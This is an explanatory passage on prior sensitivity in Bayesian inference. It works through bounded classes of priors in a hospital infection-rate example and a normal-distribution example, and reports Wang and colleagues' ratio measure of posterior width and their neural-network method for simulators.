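For the invented hospital with 3 cases in 10 patients, the beta prior gives a posterior probability of 0.3% that the true rate is above 30%. If the analyst allows any prior whose density divided by the beta prior's varies by at most a factor of 10 across rates, that probability is between 0.03% and 3%. If the factor is 100, it can be as high as 24%. A high rate therefore still looks unlikely after fairly large changes to the prior.

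In that example, the class stays equally wide whatever the data. Giving the upper function heavier tails makes it widen when the data conflict with the prior. Suppose l is half the density of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and u is the density of one with standard deviation 2, both centred on 0. Wang and colleagues measure the width of the posterior class by the ratio of the areas under the two updated functions, which would be 1 for a single posterior. With one observation and σ = 1, the ratio is 1.3 if the observation is 0, 4.9 if it is 3 and about 280 if it is 6. With an observation of 6, the probability that the true mean is above 5 could be anywhere from almost zero to 99%.

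Such a wide range means that the answer depends almost entirely on the prior. Wang and colleagues also use the ratio to check whether the data conflict with the whole class, and they use neural networks to compute the ranges for simulators whose likelihood has no usable formula.

The range is trustworthy only if the class of priors is. If experts are available, the analyst can ask them for plausible ranges. Otherwise, Wang and colleagues suggest starting from one prior and allowing reasonable changes to it, so the result is a sensitivity test rather than a guarantee. If u is zero for some task, every prior in the class rules that task out, and its upper probability stays at zero however much data arrive.
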